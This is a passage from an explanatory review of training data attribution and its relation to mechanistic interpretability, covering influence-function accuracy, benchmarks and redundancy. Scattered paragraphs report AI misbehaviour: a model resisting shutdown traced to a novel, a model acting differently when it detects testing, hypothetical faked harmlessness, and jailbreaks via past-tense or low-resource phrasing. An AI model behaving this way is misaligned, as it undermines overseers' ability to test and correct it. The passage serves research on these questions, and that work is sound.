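The added documents made up only about 1% of the training text. Memorisation doesn't easily explain the effect of the good examples, since the effect was just as clear on questions without matching documents. Part of the effect remained after fine-tuning. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on good examples made unsafe choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

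The evidence that bad examples cause bad behaviour is weaker. The rise from 45% to 51% did not extend to the other questions, and after fine-tuning this model made fewer unsafe choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Each question had two options, so random choices would give 50%, and the first and third models may have had only a slight preference either way. Removing text about AI reduced unsafe choices, which fits what Grosse and colleagues found, but the filter removed a wide range of material, so the result doesn't show that any particular novel or article was responsible. Tice and colleagues measured these choices with multiple-choice questions, and the answers may not predict what a model would write in a conversation.

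### Using attribution to choose training data

Developers can also use influence scores during training to choose what a model learns from next. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (Shu, Zhang and Hullman, 2026) does this for reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, called rollouts, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to write answers like those with high rewards. Some rollouts reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and the reward may not penalise this.

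Their method, based on TracIn, compares the gradient of each rollout with the average gradient of a set of solutions that people prefer. If training on a rollout would make those solutions less likely, its score is negative and the method discards it. The method weights the remaining rollouts in proportion to their scores. For example, three remaining rollouts with scores of 1, 2 and 3 would get weights of 0.5, 1 and 1.5.

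Across five models, the method raised exact-match accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 5.7 to 12.6 percentage points over PPO, the standard algorithm that Shu and colleagues modified. The share of problems that a model solved at least once in several attempts rose by only 0.3 to 2.8 points. This suggests that the models mostly became more reliable on problems they could already solve sometimes. Some of the gain may also come from the preferred solutions, which guide every update and which standard PPO doesn't use. The method could also discard a correct but unusual solution because it differs from the preferred ones.

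Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that developers should use attribution to learn what makes pretraining text useful, then select new text with those properties. Repeating the most influential documents could be a mistake, because a text that helped a model learn to subtract may be of little use once the model can subtract, while a text on algebra may become useful only then.

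Matlin and colleagues discuss a 2025 experiment in which Coalson and colleagues traced a small language model's toxic output to its training documents. Removing the most influential 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of all documents reduced it by 33%, but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The document scores had not separated toxic passages from common words and odd tokens in harmless text. Coalson and colleagues then looked for clusters of influential tokens and penalised the model for learning them, which affected about 2% of the tokens. This reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10, with little loss of fluency, in models of up to a billion parameters.

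This is good evidence that the selected tokens contributed to the toxicity. It doesn't show that the same approach would work on new text, or that it would beat a simple toxicity classifier with the same total computation. Matlin and colleagues propose this kind of comparison as the test of their own position. They say their position fails if selection rules derived from attribution do no better on new text than methods that need less computation, counting the computation used to find the rules.

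## Do influence estimates match what retraining would do?

Grosse and colleagues and Ruis and colleagues studied models too large to retrain, so they could not check directly whether the texts they found had caused the answers. Researchers can retrain smaller models to check this. For simple statistical models, influence estimates agree closely with retraining. For deep networks, the estimates are often almost unrelated to the effect of removing a single example, though they predict the average effect of larger changes to the data somewhat better.

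### Where the assumptions fail

The influence function accurately predicts the result of retraining if training has reached a minimum of the loss, there is only one minimum, and the change to the data is small. Logistic regression, a simple classifier, meets these conditions when training penalizes large weights, but deep networks can violate all three.

Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, either to save computation or because further training would make the model worse on new data. If a researcher then deletes an example and trains further, some of the change in the weights comes from the extra training. In the earlier example, with the model y = wx and the points (1, 1) and (1, 3), training might stop at w = 1, short of the best fit at w = 2. Further training without (1, 1) would then move w to 3, but further training with both points would have moved it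 to 2 anyway.

When a network has more weights than training examples, its training loss has many minima, and the one training reaches depends on the starting weights. Retraining from the beginning (a cold start) can therefore produce quite different weights even if the data has barely changed. The influence function describes only the neighbourhood of the trained weights, so its estimate is closer to the result of a warm start, in which training continues from those weights without the example.

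The condition on small changes fails when researchers remove many examples at once.

*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) tested the estimates on datasets ranging from iris measurements to ImageNet. The estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for very deep and wide ones, and on ImageNet they were highly imprecise. Their quality also depended on the weight penalty, the approximation of the Hessian and the choice of test case. Many researchers instead used an easier test, such as whether influence functions could find deliberately mislabelled training examples.

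### The proximal Bregman response

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, looked for the source of the disagreement. They trained several kinds of network and deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time. They then went from full retraining to the influence estimate in five steps, and measured how much each step changed the network's outputs:

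- starting from the trained weights instead of the original random ones
- adding the damping term, which holds the weights near their trained values
- cancelling the effect of further training
- replacing the true curve with its tangent
- solving the resulting equations only approximately.

Most of the disagreement between the influence estimates and retraining came from the starting point, the damping and the unfinished training. For most networks, the linear approximation and the approximate solution contributed at most a tenth as much. The formula was therefore a good estimate of a quantity other than the effect of retraining.

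Bae and colleagues called that quantity the proximal Bregman response. It is the set of weights θ that minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ D(h(xᵢ, θ), h(xᵢ, θ̂)) + ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θ̂‖²

h(x, θ) is the network's output for input x, and θ̂ is again the trained weights. D, the Bregman divergence, measures how far a new prediction is from the current one. For the squared loss in the two-point example, it is half the squared difference. The middle term adds weight to the example z, or removes weight if ε is negative. The last term penalises moving away from the trained weights. When ε is zero, the trained weights are the best solution even if training stopped early, so the result no longer includes the effect of extra training.

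For the model that stopped at w = 1, giving (1, 3) an extra weight of ½ with λ = 1 moves w to 1.4. The influence function, a linear approximation, predicts 1.5. The other point, (1, 1), has no influence because the model already fits it exactly, although further training without it would have moved w to 3.

The table shows how well influence estimates ranked the deleted examples for five networks trained on handwritten digits. It uses Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

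| Network | Cold start | Warm start | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With only 20 deletions, the exact figures are uncertain, but the contrast between the columns is too large to be an accident.

This result gave researchers a clear target for improving their approximations, and Bae and colleagues found that the new quantity still identifies mislabelled examples. Roger Grosse, one of the paper's authors, adopted the same interpretation in the later study of language models. But under this interpretation, high influence doesn't imply what most readers would assume, that the model would have behaved differently without the training example. The novel about the computer Hal had a high influence on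 the refusal to be shut down. This means that adjusting the finished model to fit the novel slightly better, while keeping its other predictions nearly the same, would make the refusal more likely, but a model trained without the novel might have refused anyway.

The close agreement is also less surprising than it looks, because Bae and colleagues defined the target to include the damping and the unfinished training. The agreement shows that the calculation works, but not whether the target suits a given purpose.

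### How researchers score the estimates

The most direct test is to retrain without one example, but the effect is usually small compared with the random differences between training runs. *LoRIF* (2026) describes a test of only 50 deletions on GPT-2 small that took 2,550 training runs. For each of 50 random seeds, the researchers trained one model on all the data and 50 models each missing a different example.

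The usual alternative is the linear datamodeling score, which Park and colleagues introduced with TRAK. The researcher picks many random subsets of the training data, often each containing half of it. For each subset, the researcher sums the attribution scores of its examples to predict how strongly a model trained on it will show the behaviour, then trains several models on it and averages their behaviour. The score is the Spearman correlation between the predictions and these averages across the subsets.

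Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, compared influence estimates with retraining for GPT-2 small on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. They fine-tuned the model on 400 random halves of the data with 20 seeds each, 8,000 runs in all. EK-FAC estimates, averaged over ten models, scored 0.464 against the average of five runs per half. The estimates clearly contain information about what retraining would do, but they leave much of the variation unexplained. Two random halves also differ in thousands of examples, so a decent score doesn't mean that the top-ranked document mattered.

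The score also assumes that the effects of examples are additive. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that a test of summed scores can miss interactions. Suppose two documents give the town where a person was born, two others give that town's country, and the model needs one of each kind to name the person's country of birth. Of the six possible pairs of documents, four work and two fail. By symmetry, all four documents should get the same score, so every pair has the same total and the scores can't predict which pairs will fail.

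Researchers can also delete the top-ranked examples together, retrain, and see whether the behaviour disappears. Yu and colleagues did this on FTRACE-TREX, an established benchmark for tracing facts, and averaged the results over eight training runs. At the largest deletion, removing the documents that EK-FAC ranked highest reduced factual accuracy by 30%, while removing those that TRAK ranked highest reduced it by only 8%. Replacing the usual loss with the log-odds increased TRAK's reduction to 40%. Using the log-odds with EK-FAC, and scoring each document by only its ten highest-scoring tokens, increased EK-FAC's reduction to 46%. The fixes that helped on invented facts therefore also helped predict the effect of retraining.

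### Why word matching sometimes wins

When a model is too large to retrain, researchers often check whether an attribution method retrieves documents known to contain a fact. A common baseline is BM25, a keyword-search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. BM25 uses no information about the model, yet in some studies, including one by Chang and colleagues, it finds these documents more often than gradient methods do.

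One reason is that the test can make word matching easy. In Yu and colleagues' invented dataset, every function had a name that appeared only in text about that function, so BM25 could find the correct training documents by matching the name in the question. When the researchers added documents that were worded like the test questions but concerned irrelevant functions, BM25 still did well, but TRAK's recall (the share of the correct documents that it ranked near the top) fell almost to zero.

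Sindlinger and colleagues found a similar case in grammar. They ranked training sentences by how much more each influenced a correct sentence, such as "The boy hurt himself", than an incorrect one with "herself". All of BM25's top ten sentences contained the relevant construction, compared with at most 30% for the influence methods. BM25 can look up the one word that differs between the correct and incorrect sentences. For sentences such as "There are few cars", where no single word identifies the construction, the influence methods reached up to 86% and BM25 did worse. For facts, the influence methods reached at most 35%.

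A second reason is that retrieval and retraining measure different things. If a document states a fact that the model would have learned without it, a good retrieval method should find the document, but a good causal method should give it a low score. A document that never states the fact may still make the right answer more likely. BM25 can therefore score higher on a retrieval test without being better at identifying causes. Yu and colleagues add that published benchmarks disagree on whether BM25 outperforms gradient methods. These benchmarks differ in their training data, questions and tasks, so nobody can tell which difference explains the disagreement.

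### Errors in following the training run

Methods that follow the training run don't assume that training has finished, but they have other errors. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measures these errors by repeating a run exactly, except for leaving one example out of one training step, and comparing the resulting change in the final model with the predicted change.

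The largest correctable error came from the training rule. Most methods of this kind assume plain gradient steps, but developers usually train language models with AdamW, which keeps running averages of each weight's gradients and uses them to scale later steps. An example therefore still affects step sizes after training has moved on to other data.

When Deng and colleagues included this effect, the Spearman correlation for GPT-2 rose from 0.48 to 0.84 at the smallest step size they tried. For a Llama model with about a billion parameters, it rose from 0.33 to 0.67 at the smallest step size, but only from 0.16 to 0.28 at the largest. The remaining error came mostly from the tangent. This error grew with the step size and with the number of steps left in the run, because each step adds a little more. Estimates are therefore more reliable for examples near the end of training than for those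 near the beginning. This is a serious limitation for pretraining, because some of the most important learning may happen early.

### Do the methods agree with one another?

Methods that measure the same thing well should produce similar rankings. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods from four families, based on gradients, the model's internal activations, separate text-embedding models and word overlap. They fine-tuned seven language models on five datasets and had each method score 1,000 documents for each model-dataset pair.

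Rankings from different families had little in common. Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Predictions were consistently right more than 75% of the time only when both methods came from the same family. Across families, only word overlap and text embeddings exceeded 65%.

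Even among gradient methods, those with and without the Hessian were almost uncorrelated across the full ranking, although each predicted the other's choices between pairs well. This may be partly because the researchers fitted these predictions separately for each test case, so a method that exactly reversed another's ranking would still count as a good predictor of it.

The study involved no retraining on altered data, so it doesn't show which method is right. Its results do mean that a researcher who finds a striking document with one method can't assume another would have found it.

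### Randomness between training runs

The same data can produce different models, depending on the random starting weights and the order of the examples, and this would be a problem even for a perfect formula.

Vary and colleagues measured how much this matters. Let λ be the variance between runs on the same subset of data, divided by the variance that comes from using different subsets. If researchers average R runs per subset, an attribution method with a true correlation of ρ will appear to have a correlation of

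ρ / √(1 + λ/R)

For small image classifiers trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, λ was 3.43, so chance mattered more than the choice of data. A method with a true correlation of 0.5 would appear to score only 0.24 with one run per subset and 0.39 with five. For the fine-tuned GPT-2, λ was 0.39, probably in part because every run started from the same pretrained weights. Correcting for noise would raise EK-FAC's score only from 0.46 to about 0.48, so noise explains little of its shortfall. Vary and colleagues show that researchers can estimate λ from as few as two runs per subset and correct for the noise.

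The attribution scores themselves also vary. *f-INE* (2025) reports that influence functions, TracIn and TRAK all gave inconsistent scores when the researchers shuffled the training data. In one comparison, an example scored high when it appeared early in training and much lower when it appeared later.

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, propose accounting for this variation by asking how a training example changes the distribution of results that training could produce. Suppose that without a certain document every run gives an answer a probability of 0.5, and that with it half the runs give 0.9 and half give 0.1. The average is the same, so a method that predicts averages would assign the document no influence, although it affected every model. They also derive influence functions from this approach without assuming that the loss has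 a single minimum, which gives the formula a better theoretical basis for deep networks than the original derivation did.

Someone investigating a deployed model still has to choose between asking what a document did to that model and asking what it does on average across training runs. The two answers can differ even when both are calculated exactly. Repeating the model's exact run without the document would answer the first question, but the result might depend on chance details such as which batch the document was in. Averaging over many runs, as datamodels do, removes the effect of those details but doesn't describe the deployed model.

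### Deleting, repeating and rewriting

Developers mostly want to know whether they can change a behaviour by changing the examples that an attribution method finds. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tried this with four open-weight models of between 1 and 7 billion parameters. They estimated how fine-tuning examples influenced a model's tendency to decline unanswerable questions, and used these estimates to select 2.5% of the examples. In separate runs, they deleted these examples, doubled their weight, or kept the questions and rewrote the answers. They kept the order of the data fixed and compared the results with those from making the same changes to random examples.

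Deletion and doubling had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to those predicted. Rewriting the answers changed the behaviour strongly in the intended direction, usually more than rewriting random examples did.

The researchers repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests in the 7-billion-parameter model. The table gives the model's score on HarmBench, a safety test where higher scores are safer, after changes to the examples estimated to encourage refusal most. The unchanged model scored 0.841.

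| Change to the selected examples | Selected by influence | Selected at random |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Weight doubled | 0.816 | 0.853 |
| Answers rewritten to encourage refusal | 0.859 | 0.844 |
| Answers rewritten to discourage refusal | 0.416 | 0.631 |

Doubling the weight of the examples estimated to be most helpful made the model slightly less safe, and deleting them did less damage than deleting random ones. Influential examples had a much larger effect than random ones only when rewritten to discourage refusal, and even then the random examples had a substantial effect. On another test of harmful requests, the same kind of rewriting lowered the score almost equally, from 0.792 to 0.334 with influential examples and to 0.346 with random ones. Rewriting the influential examples to encourage refusal also lowered the score on a test of harmless requests from 0.516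 to 0.252.

Luo and colleagues conclude that influence can identify good places to intervene even when reweighting the examples does little. That seems right for some behaviours, but it doesn't show that those examples caused the behaviour. Rewriting an example trains the model on new content that contradicts the original. Deleting examples tests whether the behaviour depended on them, and in these experiments it mostly didn't.

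### Redundancy

A likely reason is that the model learned much the same thing from the remaining 97.5% of the data. If the data contains forty near-copies of a passage, the correct leave-one-out score for each copy is close to zero, so a more accurate method would still give scores near zero. The scores also sum to nearly zero, even though removing all forty copies could remove what the model learned from them.

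Redundancy can also make the relevant documents harder to find, but better methods can fix much of that. When Yu and colleagues increased the number of documents per invented fact from 1 to 50, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and EK-FAC's from 0.70 to 0.45. When they used the log-odds and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document, EK-FAC's recall was nearly perfect. Even a complete list wouldn't show how many of the 50 documents a developer would have to remove.

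To find out whether training examples are necessary as a group, researchers have to remove all the examples that teach the same thing and retrain. Sindlinger and colleagues did this for grammar by filtering out every sentence they could find with a given construction. In their larger models, accuracy fell to about chance or below for three of the four constructions, so the sentences removed in those three cases had been necessary as a group.

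Facts were much harder to remove. The model trained on Wikipedia had learned about 660 of the 3,221 facts that its training text supported well. After the researchers filtered out the sentences about those facts, a new model trained on the remaining text still got about 400 of the 660 right. The filter may have missed some nicknames and indirect references, and the model could guess some answers from general patterns. The text that seemed most obviously responsible for those 400 facts was not necessary for the model to get them right.

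## Which questions can each approach answer, and which can it not?

Grosse and colleagues contrast bottom-up circuit analysis, which starts from neurons, heads and weights, with top-down influence functions, which start from a behaviour. Top-down analysis needs more evidence than the model's output, because many explanations fit the same output. For example, a model that solves a maths problem may have memorised the solution or worked it out. In an extreme case, which Grosse and colleagues thought very unlikely in 2023 models but hard to rule out, a model might give harmless answers only because it has learned that users expect them. Influential training text can help distinguish these explanations, as it did when Ruis and colleagues compared factual recall with reasoning. However, such text is only indirect evidence of what the network computes. A circuit would be direct evidence, but researchers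 seldom have a complete one for a large model.

A mechanism does not determine which training data produced it, and a model with one weight is enough to show this. Researchers therefore cannot simply look for whichever explanation, the mechanism or the training data, is easier to find.

### One mechanism from two datasets

The model y = wx, fitted to the points (1, 1) and (1, 3), has w = 2, a compromise between them. Fitted to (1, 2) and (2, 4), it also has w = 2, because both points lie on the line y = 2x. The two fitted models are identical, so nobody could tell them apart by studying their weights or activations, or by ablating parts of them.

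They depend on their data in different ways. Removing (1, 3) from the first dataset halves w to 1, while removing (1, 1) raises it to 3. Removing either point from the second dataset changes nothing, because the other point still gives w = 2. The influence function correctly assigns zero influence to each point in the second dataset, because the model fits both exactly and their gradients are therefore zero. But this doesn't mean that the model learned nothing from them, since removing both would leave w undetermined.

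Influence scores are just as incomplete without the mechanism. Someone who knew only that the training example (1, 3) raises w and (1, 1) lowers it would not know that the model doubles its input.

Induction heads formed both in models that Olsson and colleagues trained only on books and in models trained on more varied text. Finding an induction head therefore reveals little about which text produced it.

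### Two mechanisms from one dataset

Training data doesn't determine the mechanism either. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) examines small networks that learn to add numbers as on a clock face, where 8 + 6 = 2. Earlier researchers had found networks that treat each number as an angle and add the angles, like moving the hour hand forward six hours from 8. Other networks learn a "Pizza" algorithm, which uses the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the dial. Pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the line identifies the sum. For example, the midpoint of 8 and 6 lies in the direction of 7, and the midpoint of 1 and 1, which have the same sum, is at 1, directly opposite 7. Which algorithm a network learns depends on its width and the strength of its attention, and the switch between them is abrupt.

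Both algorithms can give the right answer, so a user might never notice the difference. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, studied a case where the difference matters. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses as valid or invalid, using a million strings on which two rules agree. The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many closing parentheses as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires every closing parenthesis to match an earlier opening one. Both rules accept "(())" and reject "(()", for example. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings on which the rules agree.

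The researchers then tested the models on strings such as "))((", which only the counting rule accepts. Some models accepted nearly all of them and others rejected most. A third group accepted any string that began with an opening parenthesis, although they did not rely on this test for ordinary strings. One-layer models never learned the nesting rule. Deeper models learned either rule, depending on the random seed and settings such as weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

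Ranking the training strings could not fully explain why two of these models differ, because both learned from the same million strings. The influence scores might also differ between the models, since the scores depend on the trained weights, but the depth, the weight decay or the seed would have caused the models to differ in the first place.

A single model can use several mechanisms for what a researcher considers one task. For example, a model should complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary". *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares circuits for variants of tasks like this one. A circuit found on one variant often failed to explain the model's behaviour on another. A researcher who pools the variants may therefore find a circuit that describes none of them well.

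### What each approach can say

The table compares the two approaches on five questions that people ask about a model's behaviour.

| Question | Mechanistic interpretability | Training data attribution | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| What algorithm does the model run? | The steps, for small circuits and the inputs studied | Hints, such as influential documents that explain a method | Weights and activations for the steps; weights and training data for the hints |
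| Where in the network does it run? | The heads, neurons or features that matter most | The layers through which a training text affects the answer | Weights and activations; training data as well for attribution |
| On which inputs will it fail? | A prediction, if the mechanism works the same way on new inputs | The examples behind a failure that someone has already found | Weights and activations; training data as well for attribution |
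| Where did the behaviour come from? | When the mechanism formed, but not which examples formed it | Estimates of how much each example contributed | Checkpoints for the timing; training data and weights, and sometimes checkpoints, for the estimates |
| What change to the data would remove it? | No direct answer, though switching off a component may suppress the behaviour | Examples to try removing or rewriting | Training data, and enough computing power to retrain and check |

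Mechanistic interpretability may not show where a model performs a particular task, because the circuit it finds may not be specific to that task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions, in five language models. They defined a task's circuit as the attention heads and MLP layers that were among the most important on at least half of the examples. If the addition circuit were specific to addition, ablating it should reduce accuracy on addition much more than ablating another task's circuit would. On average, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the other tasks' circuits did. With a second method of finding circuits, the difference was 5.4 points. The circuits for different tasks consisted largely of the same MLP layers.

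Circuits made of single neurons were much more specific, but they varied from one example to the next. Neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit. The circuits also depended on the method. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical, while the first method's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Schoenegger and Roth found similar disagreement among methods of training data attribution.

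Predicting failures on new inputs is harder, but Li and colleagues had some success with the parenthesis models. In some of these models, an attention head distinguished the positions at which closing parentheses had outnumbered opening ones. Models with a head that did this on ordinary strings usually followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar ones. However, ablation showed that some of these heads made the model less likely to follow the nesting rule. A pattern inside a network can therefore predict its behaviour without being part of the mechanism that produces it. Li and colleagues needed a large population of models to show that the pattern was a reliable predictor, and nobody has hundreds of separately trained copies of a large language model.

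Removing data can also have side effects that would not show up in influence scores for one behaviour. Barez and colleagues discuss an experiment in which deleting some people's personal information from the training data could make a model memorise more of the personal information that remained. In other experiments, a model trained on sequences of numbers written by a second model picked up the second model's hidden bias. A person reading those sequences would see no reason to remove them.

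### Attribution patching and the influence function

The two approaches have more in common in their mathematics than in their questions. Activation patching requires a separate run of the model for each component. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 runs. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, describes a much faster approximation, developed at Anthropic with Olah, Elhage and others:

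M(a + δ) − M(a) ≈ ∇M(a) · δ

Here a is a component's activation on one prompt, and δ is the change that turns it into the activation from another prompt. M is a measure of the output, such as the score for "Potter" minus the score for "Smith". The gradient ∇M(a) measures how fast M changes as the activation changes. One backward pass gives this gradient for every component at once. The backward pass and an ordinary run on each prompt together take about as much computation as four runs, which is 30,000 times less than patching each head separately. To estimate an ablation, the researcher sets δ to −a.

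The influence estimate for removing an example z has a similar form when written in two steps:

Δθ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

change in f ≈ ∇f(θ̂) · Δθ

The second step multiplies the change in the weights, Δθ, by the gradient of the behaviour, just as attribution patching multiplies δ by the gradient of the output. Both methods replace a curve with its tangent. But in attribution patching the researcher knows δ exactly, from running the model on both prompts, whereas Δθ is itself an estimate. For the points (1, 1) and (1, 3), where the estimate was half of the true change, the whole error comes from the first step, which has no equivalent in attribution patching.

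Attribution patching can still be badly wrong. Suppose the later layers square an activation a, so M = a², and a is 1. Ablating the component changes M from 1 to 0, a true effect of −1. The gradient is 2 and δ is −1, so the estimate is −2, twice the true effect. Adding a term for the curvature, ½ × 2 × (−1)² = 1, corrects the estimate to −1.

Zhang and Wang (*When Attribution Patching Lies*, 2026) measured this error in language models with up to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects, depending on the model and task. Most of the error came from how the rest of the network responded to the change, so they added a curvature term like the one above, calculated through all the later layers. The Hessian in this term describes how the output curves as an activation changes, and it never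 has to be inverted.

The correction reduced the error from 7.4% to 0.6% in one case, but only from 69% to 66% for factual recall in the small model Pythia-410M. On another task, it overshot and raised that model's error from 22% to 47%. Dividing the change into five smaller steps and correcting each one reduced that error to 18%.

Errors that make an important component look unimportant are the most harmful, because researchers are unlikely to check that component again. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identified two kinds of failure that cause such errors. One occurs when an attention head already gives a single token nearly all of its attention. A slight change then has almost no effect, so the gradient is close to zero, even though the full change would redirect the head's attention. Gradients vanish in a similar way for training documents that a model already predicts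 well.

Attribution patching's estimates can also be poor overall. In a test in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), they accounted for only 27% of the variation in the true effects of patching connections between components. Nanda recommends using attribution patching to find candidates, then checking them by actually patching them. This may not take many runs, since in an experiment on GPT-2 in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), four components accounted for 80% of the error in the estimates.

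### Is attribution a single problem?

In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) propose treating these methods as one family. In their framework, attribution means scoring each part of the input, each training example or each component of the model by how much it contributed to an output. They argue that researchers use the same three techniques in all three cases.

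| Technique | Parts of the input | Training examples | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change one and observe the effect | Cover part of an image | Retrain without an example | Activation patching |
| Use gradients | Saliency maps | Influence functions and TracIn | Attribution patching |
| Fit a linear model to many changes | LIME, which hides random parts of the input | Datamodels | COAR, which ablates sets of components |

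The framework helps researchers find gaps. Zhang and colleagues listed methods that use the Hessian to score inputs and training examples, but none that do so for components, and suggested developing one. Zhang and Wang's correction is one such method. The framework also makes shared problems easier to see. Ablating one head may change nothing if another carries the same information, just as deleting one near-copy of a document may change nothing. Researchers can use the Shapley value in both cases.

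The framework hides how different the interventions are. Anyone with the model can patch a head again and get the same result, but the result of retraining depends partly on chance. The effect of a training example is therefore much harder to estimate and check, even though the formulas look alike.

More importantly, scores don't describe an algorithm. Patching could give high scores to both heads in the induction circuit without revealing what either does. Elhage and colleagues learned what each head does by reading the weights. Methods that add up the scores of separate components lose even more, because a circuit consists largely of interactions between components. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this loss in COAR, and they also accept that sparse autoencoders don't fit their three techniques. Their framework is a good guide to methods for ranking things, but it leaves out much of what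 Olah and colleagues meant by understanding a circuit.

Zhang and colleagues also want researchers to combine the types of attribution, for instance to study how neurons come to encode patterns in the training data. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) is one of several later attempts to connect circuits with data by experiment.

### Does explaining a model require studying its training?

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that however well researchers study a finished model, a science of AI also has to explain how training produces the model's behaviour. They criticise a habit of "fixing it in post", a film-making phrase for leaving problems to be corrected after shooting. When the image generator DALL-E 2 produced mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", OpenAI added words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. The pictures became more varied, but the model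 was as biased as before. Biderman and colleagues would rather ask why it developed the bias and how different training could have prevented it.

They also argue that studying only a finished network can mislead researchers. Neurons that respond to only one category of image once seemed a promising way to understand networks. Later research found that such neurons could make a network perform worse, and then that they were left over from an early stage of training. A researcher with only the final weights could have described these neurons accurately and still misjudged their importance. Sparse autoencoders can also produce plausible features from a network with random weights, so comparing a trained network with an untrained one is a simple precaution.

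They also argue that a theory of the training process would be more general than a circuit, because it would apply to every model that the process produces. A circuit describes one set of weights, and researchers often don't know whether it exists in a larger model or in one trained from a different seed.

This position only partly supports training data attribution. Biderman and colleagues also want to explain the effects of the architecture, the training objective and the order of the data, and a ranking of documents covers none of these fully. The theory they want also barely exists. Developers can predict a model's final loss fairly well from its size and the computation used to train it, but not most of its capabilities or biases. Barez and colleagues, three of whom also co-wrote the position paper, observe that nearly all the evidence for early warning signs inside networks is retrospective,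 since researchers first found the finished mechanism and then searched earlier checkpoints for signs of it.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) sets out several goals for which the trained model alone may be enough: monitoring models for signs of dangerous reasoning, editing their mechanisms, predicting their behaviour in new situations, and learning from the knowledge they contain, for example about how proteins fold. The paper defines understanding a network's decisions as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve another practical goal. By this standard, someone who knows that a model computes y = 2x understands it completely, whichever dataset it was trained on.

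Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently when there were signs that it was being tested, which made its safety tests hard to interpret. Researchers at Anthropic found a direction in its activations that they could use to suppress its awareness of being tested, then tested the model again. They did not need to know which training text had taught it to recognise tests. Outsiders often have no alternative to studying a model's internals, because many developers publish a model's weights but not its training data.

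Biderman and colleagues accept that quick fixes are often necessary, but point out that they fail easily. Safety training can break down when a user phrases a harmful request in the past tense or in a language with little training data. A repair based on a circuit could fail in the same way if the model uses another mechanism for the rephrased request. The experiments on variants of a single task suggest that it might.

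Which approach is more useful depends largely on whether a developer will train another model. For a model already in use, switching off a component may be the only practical repair, and how that component arose matters less. For the next model, the old circuit may be a poor guide, because changing the depth or random seed can lead to a different mechanism. The developer then has to decide which data to keep, which Barez and colleagues consider an important use of training data attribution.

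## Can a circuit be traced to the data that formed it?

Grosse and colleagues expected influence functions to miss the formation of complex circuits because the method describes only small changes around the trained weights. They checked their estimates against the proximal Bregman response, which is also local, and left open how well the response captures what happens during training.

The induction circuit shows how this could go wrong. An induction head is useful only if a previous-token head has recorded, at each position, which token came before. As a simplification, let a be the strength of the previous-token head, b the strength of the induction head, and f = ab the circuit's effect on the output. If a and b are both zero early in training, strengthening either head alone does not change f. Both derivatives are therefore zero, and the formula gives every training example zero influence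 on f, although the finished circuit, with a = b = 1, has f = 1. Later in training, at a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, the derivatives are no longer zero, and following the tangent to a = b = 1 gives f = 0.6. This is still too low, but the formula can now give helpful examples more influence than useless ones.

There was already evidence that the statistics of the data matter. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) summarises an experiment by Chan and colleagues (2022) on models that learned to label images. A model could either memorise the labels in its weights or work them out from labelled images earlier in the sequence. It relied more on the earlier images, and memorised less, when similar images came in bursts, when images within a class varied more, and when class membership was not fixed. Both abilities reached a high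 level only when the data had a few very common labels and many rare ones. Words in ordinary text are distributed similarly. But these are properties of a whole dataset, so they don't show which passages formed a particular circuit.

### Tracing a head to its training text

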